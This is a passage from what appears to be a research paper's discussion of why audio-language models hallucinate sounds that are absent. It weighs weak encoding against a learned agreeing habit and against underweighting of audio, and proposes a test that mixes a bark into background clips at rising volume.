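These results rule out weak encoding as the only cause, because models can often reject an absent sound after a change to the decoding, the adapter or the wording of the question, even when the encoder is unchanged. Weak encoding probably still contributes to errors on plausible sounds and environmental recordings, where giving the audio more weight helped least or did harm.

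A learned habit is the best-supported cause of hallucinations on presupposing questions and of Whisper's stock phrases. The gains on Clotho-AQA fit a different cause, that the model underweights the audio. But the two are hard to tell apart even when a fix succeeds, because doubling the audio evidence can overcome a strong habit as well as correct for underweighting.

A more direct test would mix a bark into a background clip at increasing volume and record how far the model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" at each level. A habit of agreeing would raise this gap by the same amount at every volume, including when there is no bark. If the model neglected the audio, the gap would grow too slowly as the bark got louder. Weak encoding could produce the same slow growth, but then a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output would also be poor at detecting the quieter barks.
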